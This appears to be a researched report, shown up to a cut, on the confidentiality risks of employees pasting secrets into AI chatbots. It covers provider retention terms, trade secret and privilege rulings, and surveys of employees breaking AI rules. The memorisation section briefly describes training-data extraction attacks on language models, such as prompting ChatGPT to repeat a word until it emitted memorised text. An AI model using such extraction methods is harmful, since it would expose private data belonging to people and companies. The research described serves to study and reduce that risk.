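Amazon warned employees in January 2023 against putting confidential information into chatbots, and Apple restricted ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot for some workers that May, according to Fortune (2023). *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* (Tangermann) describes how Amazon later declined to add more outside coding tools and pushed its own, Kiro, before giving in to staff who wanted OpenAI's Codex and Claude. Amazon had a commercial reason to favour Kiro, so the later restriction may have had little to do with protecting confidential information.

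Deutsche Bank blocked the ChatGPT website in 2023 while it worked out how to use such tools, according to HR Brew (2023). Verizon, the American telecoms company, blocked the site for fear of losing control of customer information and source code, according to Tech.co's *Businesses That Have Banned AI Platforms Like ChatGPT*. It is less clear whether Apple, Deutsche Bank and Verizon have kept these rules unchanged.

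### Where a pasted passage goes

When an engineer pastes confidential source code into a chatbot to ask why a program crashes, the browser encrypts the text and sends it to the provider, whose servers decrypt it so that the model can process it. The text may pass through other companies on the way. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists cloud companies that resell models, aggregators that offer many models through one interface, and relays that pass requests on under an unrelated web address. Often a single setting switches a program from one route to another. Each company that handles the text may keep a copy under its own terms, so the engineer may know the name of the model without knowing who received the code.

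The provider then stores the text, at least for a while. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published these terms for their chatbots by the end of 2025:

| Provider | Consumer account | Enterprise account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeps chats until the user deletes them, then usually erases them within 30 days; may train on them unless the user opts out | Employer controls retention; no training by default |
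| Anthropic | Usually erases deleted chats within 30 days; may keep data for up to five years if the user allows training | Employer can set retention; no training by default |
| Google | Keeps chats for 18 months by default, or up to 72 hours if the user turns activity history off; may train on saved chats | Employer can set retention; no training outside the customer's organisation without permission |

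Terms like these can change within months. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not normally train on consumer chats. Enterprise customers also worry about data retention. Microsoft blocked its employees from using Claude Fable 5 on 10 June 2026 for this reason, according to FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models* (2026). An employer therefore has to check the terms for each model and account type, and again when the provider releases a new model.

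People at the provider may read the code. Google has told consumer users of Gemini not to enter anything they would not want a human reviewer to see, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. OpenAI and Anthropic let authorised staff read some conversations, for example to investigate abuse. In 2026, Anthropic employees read dozens of flagged conversations from the company's feedback platforms, although these came from contractors rather than customers. Enterprise terms usually narrow this access, but providers that check for abuse often keep some right to read conversations.

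The provider may also use the code for training. In 2023 OpenAI reserved the right to train on what people typed into ChatGPT. In late April, after the Samsung incidents, it announced that users would be able to opt out and that it would automatically exclude business subscribers' conversations (Gordon). This difference between consumer and business accounts largely remains. An employee who uses a consumer account without opting out may therefore allow training that the employer would have refused.

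### Breaches, shared links and court orders

A breach can expose stored text to strangers. On 20 March 2023, nine days after Samsung's chip division allowed ChatGPT, OpenAI took the service offline because a software bug was showing some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that the first message of a new conversation might also have been visible to someone else. That message could include source code like the Samsung engineers'. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found an open database at the Chinese developer DeepSeek with more than a million log entries, some containing chat history. The 2026 intrusion at Fireworks AI exposed Notion users' chats through a supplier that many of those users had probably never heard of.

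Users can also publish a conversation without meaning to. ChatGPT lets users create a link that opens a chat for anyone who has it. In summer 2025 the magazine Fast Company found thousands of these shared chats in Google's search results. Users had ticked a box to make them discoverable, but many probably hadn't understood what that meant, and OpenAI withdrew the option within days. Forbes then reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. An engineer who shares a chat to show a colleague the chatbot's answer could easily share the pasted code too.

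A court can make a provider keep text that it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise, and the duty to keep new data ended that September. A consumer who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore could not rely on its being erased within the usual 30 days. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed. The plaintiffs' lawyers work under confidentiality rules, so giving them the conversations is far from publishing them, but removing a user's name does little to protect a secret in the text itself.

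All of these events involved stored copies, which exist whether or not the provider trains a model on them.

### Will a model repeat a secret to a rival?

The most often mentioned fear is that a model will learn one company's secret and reveal it to a competitor. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Each time a passage is repeated in the training data, it shifts the model's weights in the same direction, and after many repetitions the model may be able to complete the passage from its first few words.

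Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated hundreds of thousands of samples, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed 604 of them, some of which included people's names and contact details. A few passages came from a single training document, but in the examples the researchers list, that document repeated the passage at least ten times. Those examples therefore don't show that a model would memorise a passage from a pasted document if it appeared there only once.

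Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about a thousand times as often, on average, as a passage that appeared once. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted passages into a model's training data and also found that it needed a fair amount of repetition to learn them word for word.

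Developers remove many duplicates before training, which lowers the risk further, but source code is harder to deduplicate. An engineer fixing a program may paste it 20 times in an afternoon, each time with a few lines changed, and colleagues may paste their own versions. A filter for exact copies would miss many of these. The training data would then contain the secret more than once, even if each employee remembers using the chatbot only occasionally.

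A rival would also need to get the text out of the model. Carlini and colleagues later showed that larger models memorise more, and that prompting a model with a longer piece of the original text makes it more likely to reproduce the rest. Someone who already has part of a secret program is therefore best placed to extract the remainder. Safety training hides some memorised text but doesn't remove it. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and for about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data. They confirmed these by matching them against public web pages, so they would not have recognised a private document that somebody had pasted into a chat.

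The closest thing to a documented disclosure is probably a case at Amazon. In January 2023 Business Insider reported that an Amazon lawyer had warned staff about ChatGPT answers that closely resembled existing company material. But ChatGPT was less than two months old, and its underlying model had been trained mostly on text written before late 2021, so public documents or coincidence explain the resemblance better than employees' chats do.

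There seems to be no confirmed public case of a chatbot revealing a secret typed in by one company's employee to another company. This is only limited reassurance, because the victim would not see the answer and the rival might not recognise it as anyone's secret. A model could also learn the idea behind a process without repeating any of the words, which is much harder to test for. Still, text pasted once is more likely to leak through a stored copy than through the model's memory, so Samsung had better reason to worry about outside servers than about other users getting the text from the model.

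### What a ban closes and what a contract closes

A total ban blocks all of these paths if employees obey it, though they may not. An enterprise contract blocks fewer of them but lets employees use the tool.

| Path to disclosure | Does an enterprise contract close it? |
|---|---|
| Training on the text | Yes, unless the customer agrees to it |
| Storage by the provider | No, but the employer can usually shorten it |
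| Reading by the provider's staff | Partly |
| Breach at the provider or a supplier | No |
| Public link to a chat | Yes, if the administrator limits sharing to the organisation |
| Court order to the provider | Partly; the 2025 order left out ChatGPT Enterprise, but another might not |

Some providers also offer "zero data retention", under which they do not store a request once the model has answered it. Of the options short of a ban, this one best limits exposure to breaches and court orders, because the provider holds little that anyone could steal or demand. It usually requires special approval and may not cover every feature, since some, such as conversation history, depend on stored data.

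Neither rule can retrieve text that employees have already pasted. Samsung told staff in March 2023 that it could not get back what they had entered, and its later contract with OpenAI would not by itself change the terms for those earlier conversations. A contract also does not protect code that an engineer with ChatGPT Enterprise pastes into a personal account, where the consumer terms apply.

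## What trade secret law makes of data given to an AI tool

If an employee pastes a secret formula into a chatbot, the employer may lose the right to sue a rival who later steals it. Trade secrets are not registered, so an owner who sues has to prove that the information was still secret, and the defendant can reply that the owner had already given it away. Only one court seems to have ruled directly on whether typing information into an AI tool counts as giving it away. Lawyers also look to decisions on the related question of whether a chat with an AI tool can be confidential enough to withhold from an opponent in court.

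### The legal tests

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets three conditions:

- The information is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it.
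- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret.

Under both laws, a company can show a secret formula to staff and suppliers who owe it a duty of confidence without losing protection. But the US Supreme Court wrote in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no such duty loses the right to it.

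Both laws also let a rival work out a secret by studying a product it has lawfully bought. *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026), an article by the American law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that AI makes this easier, so some information may lose its value as a secret even if nobody leaks it.

### One formula, two accounts

Suppose a chemist at a glue manufacturer pastes an unpublished formula into a chatbot and asks why a batch hardens too fast.

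| Question | Consumer account | Enterprise account |
|---|---|---|
| Do other glue makers know the formula? | No | No |
| Is it valuable because they don't? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the AI provider owe the manufacturer a duty of confidence? | Usually not | Yes, if the contract imposes one |
| Did the manufacturer take reasonable steps? | Doubtful, especially if it allowed such accounts | Probably, if it also controls who sees the formula |

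The chemist enters the same formula and asks the same question in both cases, and the provider may run the same model. The legal answer differs because the provider has made different promises.

The usual enterprise promise not to train on a customer's data is narrower than a duty of confidence, because a provider could keep that promise and still show the data to a subcontractor. Ropes & Gray therefore also looks for confidentiality obligations, limits on human review, and rights to deletion and audit. *One prompt can cost you privilege*, from the law firm CMS, adds that a company should check whether these guarantees are in the contract or only in a policy that the provider can change on its own.

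If the chemist uses a consumer account on Monday and the enterprise account on Tuesday, the enterprise contract does not normally cover the copy made on Monday. On a strict reading of *Ruckelshaus*, the manufacturer lost its secret on Monday. The manufacturer would have a better argument under the EU test, because a copy on one provider's servers does not give other glue makers ready access to the formula. No court seems to have decided such a case under either law.

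The chemist's disobedience may also matter. The manufacturer never agreed to the disclosure, and it can argue that its ban was one of its reasonable steps. That argument seems strong as long as the formula has not spread any further, but it is also untested.

### The one direct ruling

On 5 January 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a trade secret claim because the plaintiff had shared her ideas with ChatGPT. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls it the first decision to directly address the issue.

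In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, alleged that OpenAI had taken "protocols and frameworks" she developed in conversations with ChatGPT and turned them into products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that she had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep them secret. The judge applied the rule from *Ruckelshaus* because she had given them to OpenAI by using ChatGPT.

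Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output. The judge answered that owning information does not make it secret. Trinidad also argued that the terms were a coercive contract she had no power to negotiate. The judge considered this irrelevant because she had accepted the terms and so consented to the disclosure, whether or not a court would enforce them as a contract. The claim was dismissed "with prejudice", so she cannot file it again.

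The ruling matters to employers, but it is not settled law, because it comes from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other courts. Trinidad had entered her own ideas, so the judge did not have to consider what happens when an employee breaks an employer's rule. She was also suing the company she had given the information to. A thief who took the glue formula from a laboratory computer would be a less sympathetic defendant, although the reasoning in *Ruckelshaus* would help the thief too. Trinidad also mentioned in her copyright argument that she had published her work online, which might have defeated her trade secret claim even if she had never used ChatGPT.

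### Whether a chat is confidential

Courts have dealt more often with attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between clients and their lawyers out of evidence. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on a possible defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents were privileged.

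In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan rejected the argument that Heppner's exchanges with Claude were privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because under the privacy policy that Claude's users accept, Anthropic collected what they typed, used it for training, and could disclose it to third parties, including regulators. If Heppner had typed in privileged advice from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege in that advice.

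Anthropic did not normally train on consumer chats until August 2025, so some of Heppner's chats may never have become training data. Rakoff looked at what the policy allowed, not at what Anthropic had done with these conversations. An employer that has to defend a pasted secret should expect the same approach, and proof that nobody at the provider read the text may not be enough. The National Law Review points out that a different privacy policy or a lawyer's instructions could have changed the result, and that the more important case, a client with a lawyer using an enterprise tool, was still to come.

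A Dutch judge reasoned much as Rakoff did. A suspect in a criminal investigation had asked ChatGPT to draft a message to his lawyer. CMS reports that on 12 June 2026 the Rotterdam District Court held that entering the information could count as disclosing it, because OpenAI stores it and may train on it. The prosecution received the chats. This was a first-instance ruling, and another judge could disagree.

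The UK's Upper Tribunal went further in *Munir* (2026), an immigration case. It said that a lawyer who puts client letters into a tool like ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The tribunal distinguished these "open" tools from closed ones, such as a private installation of Microsoft Copilot, the Law Gazette reported. The remark overstates how public ChatGPT is, because other people normally cannot search or read a user's chats. If a court took the remark literally in a trade secret case, the glue formula would fail even the first EU condition. But it was an aside on a point the tribunal did not have to decide.

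Other American judges have protected AI chats under a separate rule, the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Detroit held on 10 February 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer had not lost this protection by using AI. The judge called AI programs "tools, not persons", as quoted in Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) describes a similarly protective ruling from Colorado, *Morgan v. V2X*. In June a New York state judge blocked a demand for a user's ChatGPT records on the same ground, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

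These rulings conflict with *Heppner* less than they seem to. Fox Rothschild's *Privilege or Work Product* explains that a litigant generally loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary. An AI provider is not usually an adversary. The rulings would not help the glue manufacturer much, because under *Ruckelshaus* disclosing a trade secret to anyone without a duty of confidence is enough to end it.

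*Heppner* is a closer but still imperfect guide. The manufacturer can show its formula to a supplier under a confidentiality agreement and keep the trade secret, but it would often lose privilege if it showed the supplier its lawyer's advice. So a court could find that a chat was not privileged but that the information in it was still a trade secret, particularly if the chat took place under an enterprise contract.

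### When an agent opens the folder

On 2 December 2026 a court in Kansas considered whether someone can submit a file to an AI tool without uploading it. Airbnb was suing Alan Tillman over a trademark, and a protective order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting the company's confidential files to an AI tool. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Tillman instead gave an AI workspace linked to his ChatGPT account access to the files on his computer. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his own drive, but conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report.

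Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access to the files counted as submitting them, and that Tillman had violated the order. The decision interprets one court order and does not concern trade secret law. But an employee who connects an agent to a shared folder could similarly argue that doing so does not break a company rule that forbids only "uploading".

### A rule that nobody enforces

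No court seems to have decided whether a written AI policy counts as a reasonable step. The closest ruling concerns ordinary confidentiality agreements. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* reports that the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a software company had alleged enough to begin its case by saying that its employees signed such agreements. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the company would still have to prove its precautions later. The court also stressed that what is reasonable depends on the secret and its context.

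Many employers have a written ban on putting confidential data into outside AI tools, and staff break it every day. One view is that such a ban still shows reasonable care. The law requires reasonableness, not perfection, as the National Law Review puts it, and no employer can watch every browser and phone. On this view, a few disobedient employees do not show that the employer was careless. But the ban must predate the alleged theft, because a later policy does not protect earlier disclosures.

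The other view is that tolerated breaches weaken a trade secret claim. *Protecting Trade Secrets When Employees Use AI*, from another law firm, Klemchuk, argues that a sophisticated policy is worth less if employees routinely disregard it. A former employee accused of taking the glue formula could point out that half the laboratory had pasted it into consumer chatbots and that managers knew.

Both views can be right, because they describe different employers. Suppose two companies have the same policy, and each finds from its network logs that staff broke it 200 times in one month by pasting confidential data into outside AI tools. One company warns the staff concerned, blocks consumer accounts and buys an approved tool. The other files the report and does nothing more. A judge would probably find the first company's steps reasonable and doubt that the second's were. An employer that reacts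 within weeks, as Samsung did in 2023, can offer its response to a court as evidence that it took reasonable steps.

This gives employers a reason not to monitor AI use, because a company that monitors and ignores the results creates evidence against itself. But a company that doesn't monitor has little beyond its written policy to show that it protected a valuable secret. Monitoring makes more sense if the company has decided beforehand what it will do about the breaches it finds.

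### What an employer can do to someone who breaks the rule

An employer can retrain or warn the employee, withdraw access to AI tools, dismiss the employee or sue. *Hasta la vista, confidentiality* (Silvapulle, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2026) says that under Australian law, whether a dismissal is likely to stand depends on how much information the employee disclosed, how sensitive it was, whether the breach was deliberate, and whether the employee knew the rule. The employer's position is stronger if it has named the approved tools and trained staff, and weaker if the policy is missing or ambiguous, or if staff could open the chatbot on a work computer without restriction, since an employee might reasonably take that as permission.

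No published decision seems to deal with a dismissal for pasting confidential data into an AI tool. The nearest is probably the Australian case of Vickie McKenney, whom Rainbow Palm dismissed in May 2025 for transferring confidential material. The Fair Work Commission, which hears such disputes, accepted that she acted without malice. It still upheld the dismissal because of the volume and substance of the material, HR Leader reported, and it classed her conduct as serious misconduct, according to Tse (2026), in *Employee responsible for ‘non-malicious’ data breach loses dismissal case*. Most people who paste a document into a chatbot mean no harm either, but that may not save their jobs. Rainbow Palm also accused McKenney of failing to cooperate afterwards, however, and an employee who reports a mistake the same day would be in a better position.

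Discipline is riskier if the employee is already in a dispute with the employer. Gregory Baker, an academic at Macquarie University, uploaded emails and meeting records to ChatGPT to prepare a claim for permanent employment. He told the Commission he had done this, and won in August 2026, though confidentiality did not decide the case. Silvapulle and colleagues warn that an employer who disciplines someone in Baker's position may be accused of retaliation, especially if it has ignored the same conduct by others. According to Mondaq's *The AI Knows Too Much*, United States law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, so a badly drafted AI ban can also lead to an unfair labour practice charge there.

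Lawsuits over AI tools have mostly involved people leaving their companies. West Technology Group accused a former salesman of recording meetings with Otter, an AI transcription app, and forwarding more than 200 confidential messages to a personal email address. In February 2024 a federal judge ordered him to return any company documents he still had. The two sides settled that November, according to Law360's *West Technology Group, LLC et al v. Sundstrom* (2024), so no court decided whether the recordings had ended the company's trade secret protection.

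An approved AI account can help an employer prove a trade secret claim. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports an unproven allegation by Dorsia, a hospitality app, that a former engineer used a company-paid Claude account to plan a move to a rival and ignored the chatbot's warning about taking confidential information. Dorsia could hardly have quoted those chats if the engineer had used a personal account.

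### Why unreleased weights can qualify

The weights of an unreleased model fit both legal tests well. Rivals do not know them and would gain a great deal from them, and customers who use the model never receive the file. The controls in RAND's security levels, such as access lists, logs and approvals for copying, would also be evidence of reasonable steps.

Trade secret law suits model weights better than copyright or patent law does. US courts require a human author for copyright and a human inventor for a patent, but a model's weights are computed during training. Ropes & Gray notes that trade secrets have no such requirement. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said AI companies are turning to these suits partly because other areas of law offer little protection.

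A plaintiff also has to say exactly what the secret is. EACCNY, a transatlantic business association, notes that an AI system combines many parts and that courts want to know which of them are secret. A developer can easily identify weights by pointing to one file, but it is much harder to identify a training method that engineers have only partly written down.

No published ruling seems to have decided that a model's weights are a trade secret, and the law on distillation is even less certain. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* leaves open whether mass collection of a model's outputs in breach of the provider's terms is lawful reverse engineering or misappropriation. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a program collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court held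 that taking so many quotes could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them, even though each quote was public. An AI developer could argue that a rival who sends its model millions of questions is doing something similar. But a distiller does not get a copy of the weights, so a court might reject the comparison.

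## What employees say about breaking AI rules

A court deciding whether an employer's staff routinely ignored a ban needs evidence about that employer. Surveys can only show how common such breaches are in general, and they rely on people admitting to them. Most come from companies that sell AI tools, security software or advice. The largest, led by university researchers, found that nearly half of employees who use AI at work had put company information into a public tool.

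### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The consulting firm KPMG provided part of the funding, but the University of Melbourne team ran the study independently. Each country's sample had about 1,000 people and broadly matched the adult population by age, gender and region. The survey included 32,352 working people, among them business owners and self-employed people, some of whom have no employer whose rules they could break.

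The researchers asked how often people "intentionally use AI tools, including generative AI tools" in their work. The widely quoted 58% who do so "regularly" includes people who use AI once every few months. Only 31% used it at least weekly.

A second set of questions began "At your work, how often have you…" and listed things people might be reluctant to admit:

| How the question continued | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
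|---|---|---|---|
| "Uploaded company information into a public AI tool" | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| "Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" | 56% | 13% | 31% |
| "Used AI tools at work without knowing whether it is allowed" | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" | 39% | 19% | 42% |

The headline figures count everyone who did not answer "never". By that measure, 48% had uploaded company information, 44% had broken a policy and 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI. Someone who did one of these things once, two years earlier, counts the same as someone who does it every day.

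These are also percentages of employees who use AI, not of all employees. In the same survey, 27% of working people never used AI on purpose. If the researchers asked the other 73% these questions, about 35% of all working people had uploaded company information (48% of 73%) and about 32% had broken a policy (44% of 73%). People often miss this difference when they repeat the figures. Canale and Soulis, for instance, cite the 44% as a share of employees in general.

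Gillespie and colleagues describe the first item as uploading sensitive company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, but the question they print refers only to "company information", which could include a published brochure. More AI users reported uploading company information than reported breaking a policy, so at least 4% reported the first but not the second. Some of them may have uploaded something harmless, and others may have uploaded a client list at a company with no rule against it.

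### Many respondents have no rule to break

About 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, a summary of the same survey. That is 34% whose employer guides the use of such tools plus 6% whose employer bans them. Another 41% said there was no policy, and 19% didn't know.

One might expect employees with a clear rule to behave more carefully, but Gillespie and colleagues found the opposite:

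| Employer's position on generative AI | AI users who reported uploading company data or similar breaches |
|---|---|
| Ban | 67% |
| Policy guiding its use | 56% |
| Employee doesn't know | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

These figures leave out people who obey a ban by not using AI, so they don't support the researchers' suggestion that outright bans may be ineffective. Suppose two companies have 100 employees each. The first bans generative AI, and 80 people obey and stop using AI altogether. If 67% of the other 20 admit a breach, that makes about 13 people. The second company has no policy, and 73 of its employees use AI. If 33% of them admit the same conduct, that makes about 24. The company with the ban has the higher rate among AI users but about half as many people putting its data at risk.

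The 80 is invented, and the real number could be much lower. Some people do obey, since 14% of the employees who never used AI at work gave as a reason that their employer had not approved or allowed it. They make up nearly 4% of all working respondents, which is not small compared with the 6% who reported a ban. Employers may also be more likely to write a policy if they handle valuable data or have already had a leak, and staff who have read a policy can more easily recognise that they have broken it.

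The 33% in the last row seems odd because these people had no AI policy to break. They may have been thinking of a general confidentiality rule, or the figure may mostly reflect uploads that no rule forbade. Either way, we can't treat it as the share of people who knowingly disobeyed their employer.

### Other surveys and why nobody should average them

Several companies have published their own surveys. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* covers British employees, while IBM (2025) and KPMG (2024) cover Canadian employees. TELUS Digital (2025), a technology services company, surveyed staff at large American firms. PagerDuty (2026), which sells software for managing IT operations, surveyed office workers in several countries. Okta, which sells systems for managing logins and access, published *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026).

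| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 2025 | 2,003 UK employees | Had used an unapproved consumer AI tool at work | 71% |
| PagerDuty, June 2026 | 1,250 office workers at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Had used an unauthorised AI tool at work | 66% |
| Okta, 2026 | Knowledge workers in data-oriented roles | Had used an AI tool without approval | 52% |
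| IBM, September 2025 | Full-time office workers in Canada | Use personal AI apps for work, alone or alongside the employer's | 54% |
| TELUS Digital, January 2025 | 1,000 US employees at companies with at least 5,000 staff | Had entered sensitive or high-risk information into a public AI assistant | 57% of AI users |
| KPMG in Canada, 2024 | 2,183 Canadian employees | Had entered proprietary company data into a public AI tool | 24% of AI users |

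The results range from 24% to 71%, and averaging them would be meaningless because the surveys measure different acts. An employee who asks an unapproved chatbot for a synonym breaks a rule about tools but discloses nothing confidential. Another who pastes a sales forecast into a tool approved only for public information breaks a rule about data. A third, who pastes a client's contract into an AI tool at a company without an AI policy, discloses confidential data and perhaps breaks a promise to the client, but breaks no AI rule. Microsoft's figure would include the first employee, TELUS Digital's would probably include the third, and the second might not appear in either.

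IBM's figure adds the 33% of office workers who mix personal and employer tools to the 21% who use only personal ones. Some of their employers may not object to personal tools, so the figure doesn't measure how many workers break rules.

Surveys can also disagree about how many employees enter company data into AI tools. KPMG in Canada found that 24% of AI users had entered proprietary data, while a global survey that KPMG helped to fund found that 48% had entered company information. The surveys differ in countries and dates, and "proprietary" is a narrower word than "company". Only 46% of the Canadian employees used generative AI at work, so about 11% of all the Canadian employees surveyed had entered proprietary data, compared with about 35% for company information in the global survey.

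A broad definition of sensitive information can raise a survey's result considerably. TELUS Digital's definition includes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. People Matters' *AI data leaks soar as employees bypass company rules* reports that 31% had entered these, more than any other kind. Details of unreleased products or internal projects had been entered by 29%, customer records by 21%, and financial data such as margins and forecasts by 11%. The 29% and 11% figures are the most relevant to an employer worried about trade secrets, and the other two to one worried about privacy law.

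PagerDuty's results show the same effect within one survey. The company reported that 88% of respondents had shared work-related information with public AI tools, but this includes any email or meeting note. Only 31% had entered financial information or confidential documents and strategies.

Journalists and researchers change the wording again. PagerDuty's headline calls the tools "unauthorized". TechRadar's *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability* reported that the workers knew company policy did not permit the tools. In *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, also for TechRadar, Udinmwen (2026) wrote that the workers believed policy did not permit them. "Believed" is the safer word because many employees are unsure what their employer allows.

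In 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn reported that 78% of AI users were bringing their own AI tools to work. Since 75% of the knowledge workers surveyed used AI, that is about 59% of everyone surveyed. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites the figure as around 78% of all 31,000 people surveyed.

The sponsors' interests also deserve some suspicion. A company selling a remedy has reason to choose a broad question and publicise the highest number it gets, and Microsoft's announcement recommends "enterprise-grade AI", which Microsoft sells. That doesn't make its figure false, and the polling firm Censuswide did the fieldwork.

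### Do people admit what they do?

Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous but warn that it may still understate misuse because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Employees who could lose their jobs for admitting misuse have an obvious motive to hide it.

The study most often cited on this problem, *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2024), surveyed 338 university students using indirect questioning, which meant asking each student about their own AI use and then about other students' use. About 60% said they used AI, but the figure for their peers was about 90%. Since every student is also somebody else's peer, the two figures should roughly agree if everyone is honest and well informed.

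The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates in a separate survey to explain the gap. Many pointed to shame, and some thought that admitting to AI use meant admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone, according to The Hechinger Report. The researchers concluded that social desirability bias was a key cause of the gap.

The 98 students were offering explanations, though, so their answers don't measure how many people lied. Students may also overestimate how much others use AI, because they notice when a classmate has a chatbot open but not when no chatbot is open. Students similarly overestimate how much their peers drink.

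Whether the two figures conflict also depends on the exact question. The Hechinger Report says that 90% of the students believed "the average student on campus uses AI". If that was the question, the figures don't conflict, because a student who knew that exactly 60% of the campus used AI could truthfully say that the average student does. The answers about frequency are better evidence of a real gap. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas says that the median answer for other students was four to five days a week, while students' most common answer for themselves was zero to one.

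So it would be wrong to correct an employee survey by adding 30 percentage points, because the students were asked about using AI, not about disclosing an employer's secrets, and nobody knows whether office workers feel more or less shame. The Melbourne survey has a similar pair of figures: 47% of AI users had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, and 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. We can't infer much about honesty from this gap, because in an office of ten, nine people can see the same careless colleague.

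People can also honestly misjudge their own AI use. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports an experiment comparing how people said they would do simple tasks with what they then did. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. Actual AI use was significantly higher than stated for 8 of the 12 easy tasks and 3 of the 12 difficult ones. The experiment tested predictions rather than memories, but employees who use a chatbot for small tasks without thinking may also forget some of the times they pasted something into it.

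Researchers have methods for getting more honest answers to embarrassing questions. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of this field, warns that some of these methods fail because they confuse people or make the question seem more sensitive.

Some errors can make the figures too high. People who answer online surveys probably use AI more than people who don't. In the poorer countries, the Melbourne sample also had too many university graduates, who use AI more at work. The researchers removed people who answered too fast or failed attention checks, but it is unclear how carefully the companies did this in their surveys. Unrepresentative samples could offset underreporting, but the surveys alone cannot show which effect is larger. Network logs record what staff send, so they don't depend on honest answers, but they cover only the devices and accounts that the employer can see.

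### What managers believe

Executives seem more confident about AI use in their organisations than their employees' answers justify. Okta surveyed 292 senior executives and a separate group of knowledge workers. Of the executives, 90% were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used, and 95% were confident that employees used AI responsibly, but 52% of the knowledge workers said they had used AI tools without approval.

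The two groups may not work for the same companies. An executive could also see the unapproved tools and tolerate them, so the 95% is harder to reconcile with the employees' answers than the 90%. The 95% also fits poorly with Okta's finding that 58% of executives said their organisation had had an AI-related security incident or a close call in the past year. Managers misjudged the use of unapproved software long before chatbots existed. Canale and Soulis quote a review of 107 studies which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much of it their companies use.

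A survey reported by Fortune (2026) found that 78% of executives wanted to discipline employees for using unapproved AI, but only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy, and 34% did not know which tools their employer had approved. Privately, 62% of the executives thought that people overstated the risk of unapproved AI compared with the risk of not using AI at all.

PagerDuty's respondents were more likely to have been told to stop. According to TechRadar, 53% had received informal guidance or feedback telling them to do so. They worked for large companies, which may watch their staff more closely, and informal remarks from a colleague or manager are probably much more common than warnings about policy. In the TELUS Digital survey, 42% said there were no consequences for ignoring the rules.

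### The reasons people give

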